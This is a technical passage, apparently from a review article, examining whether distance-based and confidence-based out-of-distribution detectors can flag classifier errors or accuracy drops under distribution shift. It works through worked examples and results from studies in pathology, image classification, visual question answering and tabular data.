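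Flagging only the classifier's errors comes closest to what users care about, since a wrong diagnosis does harm whatever its cause. But which images a detector should flag then depends on the classifier, and changes when the classifier is retrained. A perfect detector of this kind would also raise no alarm about a new scanner if the classifier got its images right.

The example below has four tissue patches, all from known classes, with invented scores. The last three columns show whether the patch should be flagged under each view.

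| Patch | Model's label | Squared distance | Model's confidence | Flag every shift | Accept known classes | Flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | Right | 500 | 0.99 | No | No | No |
| Old scanner | Wrong | 540 | 0.60 | No | No | Yes |
| New scanner | Right | 700 | 0.95 | Yes | No | No |
| New scanner | Wrong | 620 | 0.55 | Yes | No | Yes |

An alarm at a squared distance of 600 flags both patches from the new scanner. If the aim is to flag every shift, the alarm is correct for all four patches, and the distance has an AUROC of 1. If the aim is to flag errors, the alarm misses one error and flags one correct prediction, and the distance has an AUROC of 0.5. If the aim is to accept known classes, both alarms are false. Low confidence would detect errors better than shifts, with an AUROC of 1 for errors and 0.75 for shifts.

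Averly and Chao treat the two older rules as special cases of theirs. Flagging every shifted image is correct if the classifier is always right on normal images and always wrong on shifted ones, and accepting them all is correct if it is always right on both. Real classifiers fall in between, so the best policy depends on how much worse an uncaught error is than a review. Suppose an uncaught error is 20 times as bad as a review by a pathologist. A review is then worthwhile if the probability of an error is above 5%. If the model is right about 90% of patches from the new scanner, reviewing all of them is worthwhile, but at 98% it is not.

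### Why distance and error can disagree

A classifier tends to make errors near the boundary between classes, where two labels are almost equally likely. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from a class mean. The earlier two-class example, with means (√3, 0) and (−√3, 0) and variances 1 and 0.01, shows how weakly this distance can be related to the chance of an error. If both classes are equally frequent and Gaussian, the log-odds of the first class at a point with first coordinate $z_1$ are $2\sqrt3\,z_1$. These log-odds determine the probability that the more likely label is wrong.

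| Position of the image | Squared distance to nearest class | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary, (0.1, 0) | 2.7 | 41% |
| At the class mean, (√3, 0) | 0 | 0.25% |
| Five standard deviations along the second axis, (√3, 0.5) | 25 | 0.25% |
| Five standard deviations away from the other class, (√3 + 5, 0) | 25 | Less than one in a billion |

The image most likely to be misclassified has an ordinary distance, and the two with large distances are unlikely to be misclassified. However, the last column is correct only if the Gaussian model is still accurate far from the reference data, and a real shift gives reason to doubt that. For example, a new scanner might change the embeddings of tumour tissue so that the old boundary no longer separates the classes. A large distance is therefore a reason to doubt the model's probabilities, but it does not show that the predicted label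 is wrong.

### Softmax confidence and newer detectors

The simplest way to look for errors is to use the classifier's highest class probability, often called its softmax confidence. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) cites four earlier studies, including the one by Averly and Chao, that judged OOD detectors by how well they found errors. No newer detector beat softmax confidence in any of them. In Di Salvo and colleagues' medical tests, the same score did slightly worse than chance at recognising images from new devices, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

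To learn what the newer detectors were responding to, Yang and colleagues needed images of new classes that otherwise looked like ImageNet photographs. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which includes ImageNet's own classes, so both sets came from the same collection process. They removed classes that overlap with ImageNet's, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand to exclude those people could easily confuse, such as violas and violins.

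On these images, the newer detectors did only slightly better than softmax confidence. Yang and colleagues tested nine scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, on 13 network architectures and found that the newer scores were more sensitive to covariate shift than to new classes. The covariate-shifted images might simply have been more unusual, so they used a separate network to compare images at similar distances from ImageNet. The newer detectors still responded more strongly to artistic renditions of familiar objects than to new objects.

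They also enlarged a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's prediction didn't change, but the image's rank fell by 38.4% with the ViM detector and 39.6% with ReAct. That sensitivity would help an operator watching for changes in the camera, but an alarm on the ostrich would be false for an operator looking for classifier errors.

Benchmarks disagree partly because they treat misclassified normal images differently. A test of new-class detection counts them as normal, while a test of error detection counts them as images to flag. Suppose the classifier gets 80% of normal images right, and a new-class image outscores 90% of those but only 50% of the misclassified ones. The AUROC is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If a second detector gives the misclassified images lower scores, so that a new-class image outscores 90% of them too, its AUROC is 0.90. The second detector is no better at distinguishing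 new classes from correctly classified images, and it is worse at finding errors. Yang and colleagues conclude that this effect produced newer detectors' gains on earlier benchmarks.

Averly and Chao avoid the problem by setting the threshold to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* normal images. They found that misclassified normal images usually had lower confidence than correct ones, so an operator can use a stricter threshold without rejecting more correct predictions.

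Later work partly confirms the result. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four sets of small images. With both kinds of network, scores based on class probabilities best detected misclassified test images, but other scores were usually better at detecting images from other datasets. With convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's logits led when those images were similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the images grew less similar.

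The misclassified images in that comparison came from the ordinary test sets, so the result does not cover errors caused by a new camera. Averly and Chao tested covariate-shifted images, and softmax confidence also did well on those, often better than more complex scores. Errors on these images were easier to detect with more robust classifiers, so confidence may be least reliable for weak classifiers, which most need monitoring.

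However, softmax confidence can't reveal errors that the model makes confidently. A distance computed separately from the class probabilities could in principle catch some of them. Keser and colleagues found some evidence in street scenes that a density score can single out high-risk inputs, but an operator who already has the model's confidence needs to know how much a distance adds to it.

### When CLIP monitors another model

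The distance is less informative about a classifier's errors when it comes from a different network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP embeddings to group OOD datasets by their distance from the training data. They note that CLIP may less faithfully represent fine distinctions, such as between aircraft variants or flower species, and industrial defects, such as a scratch on a known part. They also note that distances between CLIP embeddings do not necessarily match the conditions under which the classifier fails.

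The distance can stay normal when an image changes only in fine detail, even if the monitored network depends on that detail. Suppose a factory uses a specialised network to find scratches on metal parts, and a new supplier's parts have fainter scratches. The network may miss many of them, but the distances still look normal because the images show the same kind of part and CLIP produces almost the same embeddings as before.

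The monitored network may also rely on different cues from CLIP. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, the background in the training images usually matches the type of bird. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise water instead of the bird, and then mislabel a water bird photographed in a forest. The reference set contains many birds in forests, so CLIP may place this photograph close to them, making the distance small even though the label is wrong.

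In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024) tried to use CLIP's knowledge while accounting for the cues the monitored classifier uses. They built a second version of the classifier that relies on features a person would consider relevant, and treated disagreement between the two as a sign of error. The method has four steps.

1. Ask a language model, GPT-3, for visual attributes of each class, such as "whiskers" and "pointy ears" for a cat, and embed them with CLIP's text encoder.
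2. Train a second network on labelled images. It receives features from an early layer of the original classifier and produces a vector in CLIP's embedding space.
3. Score each class by the average or highest similarity between that vector and the class's attributes, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
4. Compare the two sets of probabilities for each new image.

If $p_c$ is the original classifier's probability for class c and $q_c$ is the second network's, the comparison uses the cross-entropy

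$$H(x)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log q_c$$

Suppose the original classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. If the second network gives the same probabilities, H is 0.33. If it gives "dog" only 0.2, H rises to 1.47, and the classifier has likely misclassified the image. H also reflects uncertainty, so it is 0.69 when both networks give each class 0.5, even though their outputs are identical. Subramanyam and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of validation images it accepts matches the classifier's accuracy on them. If the classifier is 90% accurate, the threshold flags the 10% of validation images with the highest H.

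They tested the method with CLIP ViT-B/32 on image corruptions, drawings and other changes of style, uneven classes, and misleading cues such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. They report in the abstract that it consistently found errors better than the methods they compared it with. This supports using CLIP to judge another model's predictions, but the method requires much more than computing a distance. An operator needs labelled training images and access to the classifier's early layers, and has to train a new network for every classifier.

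The shared early layers could also be a weakness, because if sensor noise damages the features they pass to the two networks, both may give the same wrong answer. The list of attributes matters too, since a language model with little information about a rare tissue type may describe it badly.

Subramanyam and colleagues mention a more direct option from earlier work, training a small detector on CLIP embeddings to predict whether the classifier was right. The detector can learn which directions in CLIP's space are associated with errors, whereas the Mahalanobis distance weights directions only by how much normal images vary along them. But training the detector requires a suitable set of images with the classifier's successes and failures recorded, which they note is often unavailable.

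### Using the distance to decide how far to trust a prediction

An operator can also use the distance to make predictions more cautious, without deciding whether the model is wrong about each image. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) does this by mixing a pretrained model's prediction with a fallback prediction that the operator chooses. The fallback receives more weight the farther an image lies from the training data.

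They compute their distance from the monitored model's own features. They fit a separate class-free Mahalanobis distance at each of several points in the network and average these distances to get D(x).

For the transformer ViT-B/16, they use the output of all 12 blocks and of the final normalisation layer. They report that including intermediate layers improves the signal in deep networks, possibly because early layers keep texture and noise that later layers discard. Lee and colleagues also combined layers, but they learned a weight for each one, which requires images that a plain average does not need.

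The plain average can give some layers more influence than others. Average squared distances grow with the number of dimensions, so a layer with 2,048 dimensions contributes eight times as much as one with 256. ViT-B/16 avoids this problem because its blocks all have the same width. In other networks, an operator could divide each layer's squared distance by the layer's number of dimensions before averaging.

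A small neural network g then turns the distance into a level of trust T between 0 and 1:

$$T(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{g(D(x))}},\qquad p(y\mid x)=T(x)\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)+(1-T(x))\,p_{\text{fallback}}(y\mid x)$$

All the weights of g are positive and its activation functions never decrease, so trust can't rise as the distance grows, and it approaches zero at very large distances. Ziomek and colleagues fit g on labelled validation images from normal conditions by maximising the probability of the correct answers. They need no shifted images, because normal images already vary in distance. Removing the validation images with the largest distances typically harmed performance on shifted data much more than removing the same number at random, so an operator should keep unusual but genuine images in the validation set.

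For classifiers, they mix logits instead of probabilities. Let f be the model's logit for a class after a learned rescaling, $\rho^2$ its variance, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ the mean and variance of the fallback logit, estimated from the model's predictions on training images. The mixed logit has mean and variance

$$\mu=Tf+(1-T)\mu_0,\qquad \sigma^2=T\rho^2+(1-T)\sigma_0^2+T(1-T)(f-\mu_0)^2$$

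and the softmax uses $\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi^2\sigma^2/8}$. A high variance therefore shrinks a logit towards zero. Suppose a model has logits of 4 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, with no variance of its own, and both fallback logits have mean 0 and variance 4. The probability of tumour then depends on the level of trust as follows.

| Trust, T | Mixed logit for tumour | Its variance | Probability of tumour |
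|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |

The diagnosis stays the same until trust reaches zero, but the model's confidence in it falls. A hospital that sends all predictions with confidence below 0.9 to a pathologist would already review this one at a trust of 0.9.

The distance is useful only if images with larger distances tend to have worse predictions. Ziomek and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the distance and the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The average correlation was 0.39 on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on CIFAR-100. Across nine tasks, which also included text and sensor readings, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.49. A correlation of 0.39 is far too weak to identify individual errors. If distance and loss followed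 a joint Gaussian after rescaling, it would mean that the farther of two random images has the higher loss about 63% of the time.

The correlations appear to combine normal and shifted data. If so, even a score that only separated clean images from corrupted ones would produce a positive correlation, because models do worse on corrupted images. But when Ziomek and colleagues sorted only the shifted data by distance, the model's loss still generally rose with distance, so the relationship doesn't come entirely from the difference between the two groups.

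They judged the resulting probabilities mainly by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If predictions made with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, their gap is 0.10. The table compares TrustMix with the unmodified model and with temperature scaling, which rescales all logits by one number. The corrupted images use the strongest of five corruption levels.

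| Model and images | Unmodified | Temperature scaling | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, clean | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, corrupted | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, clean | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, corrupted | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.069 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, clean | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.192 |

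TrustMix did better than temperature scaling in every row. On corrupted images, the unmodified ResNet-152 had a lower calibration error than TrustMix (0.040 against 0.069), although Ziomek and colleagues claim that TrustMix had the lowest error on shifted data, or tied for it, in every setting. Perhaps the unmodified network was underconfident on clean images, so its confidence happened to match its lower accuracy on corrupted ones. Even with TrustMix, the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was almost six times the error on clean ones.

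Better calibration did not always mean better predictions overall. On corrupted ImageNet images, the average loss of ViT-B/16 was 3.28 with TrustMix and 3.25 without it. TrustMix helped much more with a network that predicts a number from photographs of faces, reducing its loss on corrupted images from 8.36 to 1.57. A simpler method, which widens the network's margin of error as the distance grows but has no fallback, reduced the loss to 2.12, so most of the improvement came from using the distance.

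When Ziomek and colleagues replaced the Mahalanobis distance with energy, a score computed from the logits alone, the calibration error on corrupted images barely changed for ViT-B/16 (from 0.021 to 0.023) but rose from 0.069 to 0.103 for ResNet-152.

None of these experiments used CLIP as a separate monitor. An operator could put a CLIP distance into the same formulas, but fitting g would require labelled validation images, and g could learn little from a distance unrelated to the monitored model's errors. TrustMix also assigns the same trust to any two images at the same distance, regardless of the direction of the shift. At the fifth hospital in Guan and Zhou's study, the shift was large but the model performed slightly better than before. A rule of this kind, fitted on the original hospitals, would probably have needlessly lowered the confidence of the model's predictions there.

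## When can a fall in accuracy be detected without labels?

An operator may only need to know whether the model now makes more mistakes overall, not which predictions are wrong. Averaging the distance over a batch removes much of the noise in single images, as it did for shift detection. But the average still doesn't measure how often the model is wrong on the kinds of image that have become more common.

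### The change in error as an integral

Let p(x) be the density of images under normal conditions, q(x) their density now, and e(x) the probability that the model's label for image x is wrong. Under covariate shift, e(x) stays the same unless somebody retrains the model, so the error rate changes by

$$\Delta=\int e(x)\,\bigl(q(x)-p(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

The Mahalanobis distance compares q with p. It doesn't depend on e(x), which unlabelled images alone cannot reveal.

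Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write the same quantity in terms of the density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x):

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[(r(x)-1)\,e(x)\bigr]$$

The ratio r averages 1 over the reference distribution, so the change in error is the covariance between r and e. Error rises only if the images the model tends to get wrong become more common. A shift among images on which the model is equally accurate does not change the error rate, however far the embeddings move.

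The integral implies that the error rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance, since e(x) lies between 0 and 1. (Nguyen and colleagues give a bound twice as large.) This distance is half the integral of |q − p|, which is the share of images that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. A small change in the images can therefore cause only a small change in accuracy. However, an unchanged Mahalanobis distance doesn't establish that the images have barely changed. In the earlier example of a hospital with two scanners, the average Mahalanobis distance stayed the same when all the work moved to one of them.

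### Two regions with different error rates

Suppose embeddings have one dimension and normal images come from two regions, each with variance 1. Region A is centred on 0 and holds 90% of the images, and the model gets 2% of them wrong. Region B is centred on 3 and holds the other 10%, and the model gets 40% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. The class-free distance is calculated from the reference mean, 0.3, and the total variance, 1.81. A third region, C, is centred on 10 and contains no reference images.

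| New images | Average squared distance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B, as before | 1.0 | 5.8% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 2.6 | 21% |
| All A | 0.6 | 2% |
| 90% C, 10% B, with 2% error in C | 47.7 | 5.8% |
| 90% C, 10% B, with 50% error in C | 47.7 | 49% |

Changing the mix from 90/10 to 50/50 more than triples the error rate but raises the average distance only to 2.6. Replacing A with C raises the distance to 47.7, while the error rate can stay at 5.8% or rise to 49%. These two outcomes, shown in the last two rows, come from identical images, so no alarm threshold can separate them.

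An operator with labelled reference images can calculate the 21% error rate, because the reference set covers both A and B. In 1,000 reference images, the model makes about 18 errors in A and 40 in B. In the new images, A is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times as common as before and B is five times as common. Weighting the errors accordingly gives 18 × 0.56 + 40 × 5 = 210 errors per 1,000 images, or 21%. This method can't estimate errors in region C, because the reference set has no images from it.

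With real embeddings, the weights quickly become useless as the shift grows. Suppose both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the mean moves by a squared Mahalanobis distance of δ². A few reference images then receive almost all the weight, and n labelled images are equivalent to only about $n\,e^{-\delta^2}$. A shift that added 8 to the average squared distance was barely detectable in single images, with an AUROC of 0.57, but it would reduce a labelled reference set of 33,560 patches to the equivalent of about 11. Weighting becomes practical again if the operator matches the images on one number, such as the model's confidence, instead of all 512 coordinates, but this requires a further assumption about how confidence relates to error.

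### One harmful shift and one benign shift

Guan and Zhou observed one shift of each kind when they applied PathGen-CLIP to 20 batches of patches from each of two new hospitals. In the table, AUC measures how well the model ranked tumour patches above normal ones.

| Measure | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis shift, relative to baseline | About 130 | About 270 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
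| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Other measures of the shift also failed to distinguish the hospitals by the harm to accuracy. MMD and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of embeddings has to move to match the other, both rose to roughly 25 times their baselines. A classifier trained to distinguish new patches from reference patches scored roughly double its baseline at both hospitals. This means almost perfect separation, because the classifier can only guess on the baseline batches.

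The model's outputs did differ. In the reference set, its tumour probabilities clustered near 0 for normal patches and near 1 for tumours. At the fourth hospital, both groups moved towards 0.5 and overlapped, whereas at the fifth they remained well separated. Guan and Zhou turned this observation into a Confidence-based Degradation Index with two versions. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of tumour for patch i, then

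$$\text{CDI}_M=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-0.5\right|,\qquad \text{CDI}_H=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of the prediction. Both versions are 0 when every probability is 0.5 and 1 when every probability is 0 or 1. A patch with a tumour probability of 0.8 contributes 0.60 to the average in $\text{CDI}_M$ and 0.28 to that in $\text{CDI}_H$, while a patch at 0.47 contributes 0.06 and 0.003. The operator subtracts the index for the reference set from the index for the new batch, and a negative result is a warning. Neither version needs labels.

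The index had the right sign for all 40 batches in both versions. But these batches come from only two independent shifts, and an index unrelated to accuracy would have the right sign for both shifts one time in four.

The size of the change in the index is also a poor guide to how much performance falls. With two classes, $\text{CDI}_M$ equals twice the average confidence minus 1, so a fall of 0.05 to 0.06 means that average confidence fell by only about three percentage points. AUC fell by roughly 0.24. If the model's scores for each class were Gaussian with equal variances, a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.70 would reduce the best achievable accuracy on a balanced batch from 88% to 64%. An operator who assumed that accuracy had fallen by the same three points as confidence would miss most of that loss. The index also moved further at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, although performance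 changed much less at the fifth.

A scanner could also reduce accuracy without reducing confidence. If a colour cast made all tissue look like tumour, and the model gave every patch a tumour probability of 0.9, $\text{CDI}_M$ would be high, at 0.8, while accuracy on a balanced batch would be 50%. The index can also fall when accuracy does not. If the model is usually less confident about tumours than about normal tissue, a batch with more tumour patches will have a lower average. Guan and Zhou ruled this out by keeping every batch half tumour and half normal, which a hospital without labels cannot do.

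They recommend using the two signals together, with the distance as an early warning and the index as evidence of harm.

### Shifts in tabular data

Nguyen and colleagues provide a larger set of examples. They tested two prior-fitted networks (PFNs), TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 shifts. PFNs take labelled rows of a table as input and predict the labels of new rows without retraining. Seven of the datasets were ordinary tables, and the other seven held images or text that a separate encoder had turned into vectors. They computed the Mahalanobis distance from the PFN's internal representations, not CLIP embeddings, and each test compared batches of 128 rows.

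On four of the ordinary tables, the detectors found a clear shift although accuracy changed little. The last four columns give the AUROC for distinguishing shifted batches from normal ones.

| Dataset and shift | Change in accuracy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | MMD | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients, from emergency to elective admissions | +2.3 points | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.869 |
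| Bank marketing calls, from before to after the crash of September 2008 | −4.4 points | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credit-card clients, from university to graduate education | −2.8 points | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.764 |
| Income survey, from one US state to another | −3.1 points | 0.968 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.833 |

The Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and MMD exceeded 0.9 on all four. The highest class probability exceeded 0.9 only on the bank data, and energy reached 0.722 on the income survey. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless describe every detector in their comparison as exceeding 0.9 on all four.

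"Benign" has a particular meaning in this study. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, the smallest fall that Hoeffding's inequality could distinguish from chance with 1,280 test rows:

$$\Delta^*=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{1{,}280}}\approx 0.048$$

With 10,000 rows, the limit would have been 1.7 points, and the same falls on the bank, credit and income data would have counted as harmful. The threshold depends on the amount of data rather than on how much harm an error does. A hospital might well care about a fall of 4.4 points. The diabetes data are the clearest example of a benign shift because the distance separated the batches perfectly while accuracy rose.

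The Mahalanobis distance also missed harmful shifts. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on normal data, it flagged only 43% of batches on Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points, and 18% on Waterbirds, where accuracy fell by 11.6 points. The shifted Waterbirds images showed water birds on land and land birds on water. Like the earlier example of a water bird in a forest, such images can lie close to the reference set even when the classifier mislabels them.

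### Distance and performance across test sets

A study of visual question answering seems to suggest the opposite. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, on the VQAv2 dataset and tested it on VQAv2 and nine other datasets. For each test set, they computed the average Mahalanobis distance from the VQAv2 training data, using the square-root form of the distance rather than the squared form. Accuracy tended to be lower when the distance was larger, with correlations of −0.63 for question embeddings, −0.74 for image embeddings and −0.78 for the two combined.

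These correlations are based on only about ten test sets. With ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for −0.78 is −0.95 to −0.30, and the interval for −0.63 extends almost to zero.

The distant test sets were also harder before fine-tuning. Three differed from VQAv2 in both images and questions, and required reading text in the image, using outside knowledge or interpreting poor-quality photographs taken by users. Before any fine-tuning on VQAv2, PaliGemma averaged 20.1% on these three and 45.7% on the six sets closer to VQAv2. After fine-tuning, it averaged 37.8% and 75.1%. Part of the correlation therefore seems to come from task difficulty rather than distance from the training data.

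A test set can have a small distance even when accuracy falls. IV-VQA and CV-VQA both contain photographs from which an editor has removed an object. In IV-VQA the object was irrelevant to the question, and accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 86.3% on ordinary VQAv2 images. In CV-VQA the removal changed the right answer, and accuracy was 69.4%, yet CV-VQA had the smallest distances of all. Huang and colleagues treat it as an outlier and suggest that its small size or a flaw in the dataset is the cause. Another possible reason is that removing one object hardly changes the average embedding, even when the question is about that object.

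The other pair is AdVQA and OK-VQA. People wrote the AdVQA questions to make a model fail, which directly selects for high e(x). The images and questions in AdVQA are close to those in VQAv2, and Huang and colleagues class it as a near shift. Accuracy on AdVQA was 49.8%, almost the same as the 48.3% on OK-VQA, which they class as a far shift.

Embeddings from PaliGemma, or from the separate image and text encoders that the study also used, may behave differently from CLIP's. A larger obstacle to using the correlation for monitoring is that it compares unrelated datasets. A hospital that changes its scanner has only one shift to judge, and that shift may be an exception to the correlation, as CV-VQA was.

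### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If predictions with a given confidence are correct as often after the shift as before, the operator can estimate the new accuracy from confidence alone. This means reweighting the labelled reference images by one number, the confidence, instead of the 512 numbers in the embedding. If the model is also well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, the estimate is the average confidence of the new batch.

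In 2022, Saurabh Garg and co-authors proposed a version that works without calibrated probabilities. The operator chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled reference images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. For example, if accuracy is 90% and 90% of the reference images have a confidence above 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If only 78% of the new images exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The estimate assumes that the share of images above the threshold still equals the model's accuracy after the shift.

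Nguyen and colleagues give a set of conditions under which the fall in average confidence matches the fall in accuracy:

- The model is calibrated on normal data.
- A share α of the new batch comes from a source so distant that the model gives every image from it the same prediction, and the rest of the batch is normal.
- The model's confidence in that one prediction equals the frequency of the predicted class among the distant images.

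Suppose accuracy and average confidence are both 90% on patches from working scanners, and 30% of a new batch comes from a faulty scanner. The model calls every patch from the faulty scanner normal, with a confidence of 0.55. Average confidence over the batch, which serves as the estimate of accuracy, is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.795. If 55% of the faulty scanner's patches really are normal, accuracy is also 79.5%. If only 25% are, accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 25% = 70.5%, and the estimate is nine points too high. Without labels, the operator cannot tell which is true. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe the collapse to a single prediction as an idealised limit.

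The highest of K class probabilities is at least 1/K, so average confidence can't fall below 1/K. On Covertype, a forest dataset with seven classes, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9% when the test data moved to higher elevations. Average confidence could not have fallen below 14.3%, so using it as an estimate of accuracy would have given a figure at least seven percentage points too high. A fall close to that minimum would still have indicated a serious problem.

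Any method for estimating accuracy without labels for the new data, however refined, needs assumptions. Suppose 90% of new patches fall in a region without reference images, and the model classifies all of these as normal. They could all be normal or all be tumours, and the labelled reference data, the new images and the model's outputs would be the same in both cases. A method that uses only these inputs must therefore return the same estimate in both. The true accuracies differ by 90 points, so the estimate is wrong by at least 45 points in at least one case.

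Garg and co-authors proved a stronger result, that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier. A perfect accuracy estimator would reveal the labels. One could reverse a two-class model's predictions on a small group of images and use the estimator to check whether accuracy had risen. If it had, the reversed predictions would be right for most of the group, and repeating this for every group would produce the best classifier. A method that estimates accuracy well on a benchmark has therefore relied on an assumption that happened to hold for that benchmark's shifts.

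### Tests based on disagreement

Another approach tests whether classifiers that fit the labelled data can give different answers on the new images. Detectron, published by Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Rahul Krishnan in 2023, trains a small group of classifiers to contradict the original model on the new batch while agreeing with it on normal data. It raises an alarm if they can contradict the model more often on the new batch than on a batch of normal images. Region C shows why this can work. A classifier can reverse every prediction there without making any extra errors in A or B, so the reference data don't support the original predictions in C.

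However, a classifier's predictions can lack support and still be correct. The earlier two-class example had means (√3, 0) and (−√3, 0), variances 1 and 0.01, and a scanner that moved every embedding by 0.5 along the second axis. Suppose the classifier labels images by the sign of the first coordinate $z_1$, and the scanner doesn't change the correct labels. The classifier's error rate stays at 4.2%. A second classifier that uses the sign of $z_1-6z_2$ has an error rate of only 6.9% on normal images, but it disagrees with the first on about 5% of normal images and 43% of the new ones. A disagreement test would probably raise an alarm, even though the first classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

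Nguyen and colleagues describe two successors to Detectron. In 2023, Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg derived bounds on the error rate from the difference between disagreement on new data and disagreement on normal data. D3M, a 2025 method from a group that included Nguyen and Krishnan, is a three-stage Bayesian test with explicit guarantees on its rates of false and correct alarms. All three methods need a trained classifier whose weights can be changed.

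Their own method, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), adapts the idea to PFNs.

1. Take 128 labelled normal rows, called anchors, and an unlabelled batch of 128 rows.
2. Record the model's predictions for the batch.
3. Train only the last part of the model for 50 steps, rewarding it for labelling the anchors correctly and for contradicting its recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Record the final loss on the anchors and restore the original weights.
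5. Repeat this with 50 normal batches, and raise an alarm if the anchor loss for the new batch is lower than about 95% of theirs.

An unusually *low* loss raises the alarm because of how the two goals interact. If $g_a$ is the gradient of the anchor loss, $g_d$ the gradient of the disagreement loss and η the step size, one step changes the anchor loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert^2-\eta\,\langle g_a,g_d\rangle$$

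When the batch resembles the anchors, training the model to contradict the predictions on the batch makes it fit the anchors' labels less well. The inner product is then negative, and the anchor loss falls slowly or rises. When the batch is unlike the anchors, the two goals hardly interfere and the anchor loss falls further.

The table averages the alarm rates that Nguyen and colleagues report for each dataset, with thresholds set to give a 5% false alarm rate on normal data. A good harm detector would have a low rate in the middle column and a high rate in the right column.

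| Detector | Seven benign shifts | Seven harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% | 64% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 39% | 65% |
| MMD | 83% | 94% |
| Highest class probability | 55% | 95% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 53% | 77% |
| CALD with TabICL | 43% | 95% |

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance raised more alarms on benign shifts than on harmful ones. The relative distance cut the benign alarms by more than half and detected as many harmful batches as the ordinary distance, though it still missed a third of them. This fits the algebra, because the relative distance ignores directions in which the classes do not differ, and a shift in those directions often leaves predictions unchanged. Ignoring those directions makes it worse at detecting new scanners but may make it better at detecting harmful shifts.

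CALD did best with TabICL, but its lead over the model's own highest class probability was modest. The two detected harmful batches equally often, and CALD's alarm rate on benign batches was 12 percentage points lower. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset partly by looking at known shifted data, an advantage that a deployed monitor would lack. The method's guarantee of at most about 7% false alarms on normal batches therefore does not cover these results. They report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

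CALD can also raise an alarm when data are unfamiliar but accuracy has not fallen. TabPFN's anchor loss differed by 0.352 between normal and shifted batches on the diabetes data, where accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but by only 0.069 on Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points. In a simulation with two Gaussian classes, a harmless shift of 0.7 standard deviations rarely caused an alarm, but harmless shifts of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations did. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method works when new data lie very far from the reference data, but the condition for their proof failed on all ten datasets they checked.

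For CLIP, the disagreement test that needs the least compute would keep the encoder frozen and train competing linear classifiers on its embeddings. This would require labelled reference images, and the method would no longer be training-free.

### When distance tracks harm, and when no unlabelled method can

Distance is a reliable guide to harm when a single known fault causes the shift and only its extent varies. Suppose a share a of new images comes from a faulty scanner and the rest are normal. If D is the average squared distance of normal images and E their error rate, and D* and E* are the same quantities for faulty images, then

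$$D_{\text{new}}-D=a\,(D^*-D),\qquad E_{\text{new}}-E=a\,(E^*-E)$$

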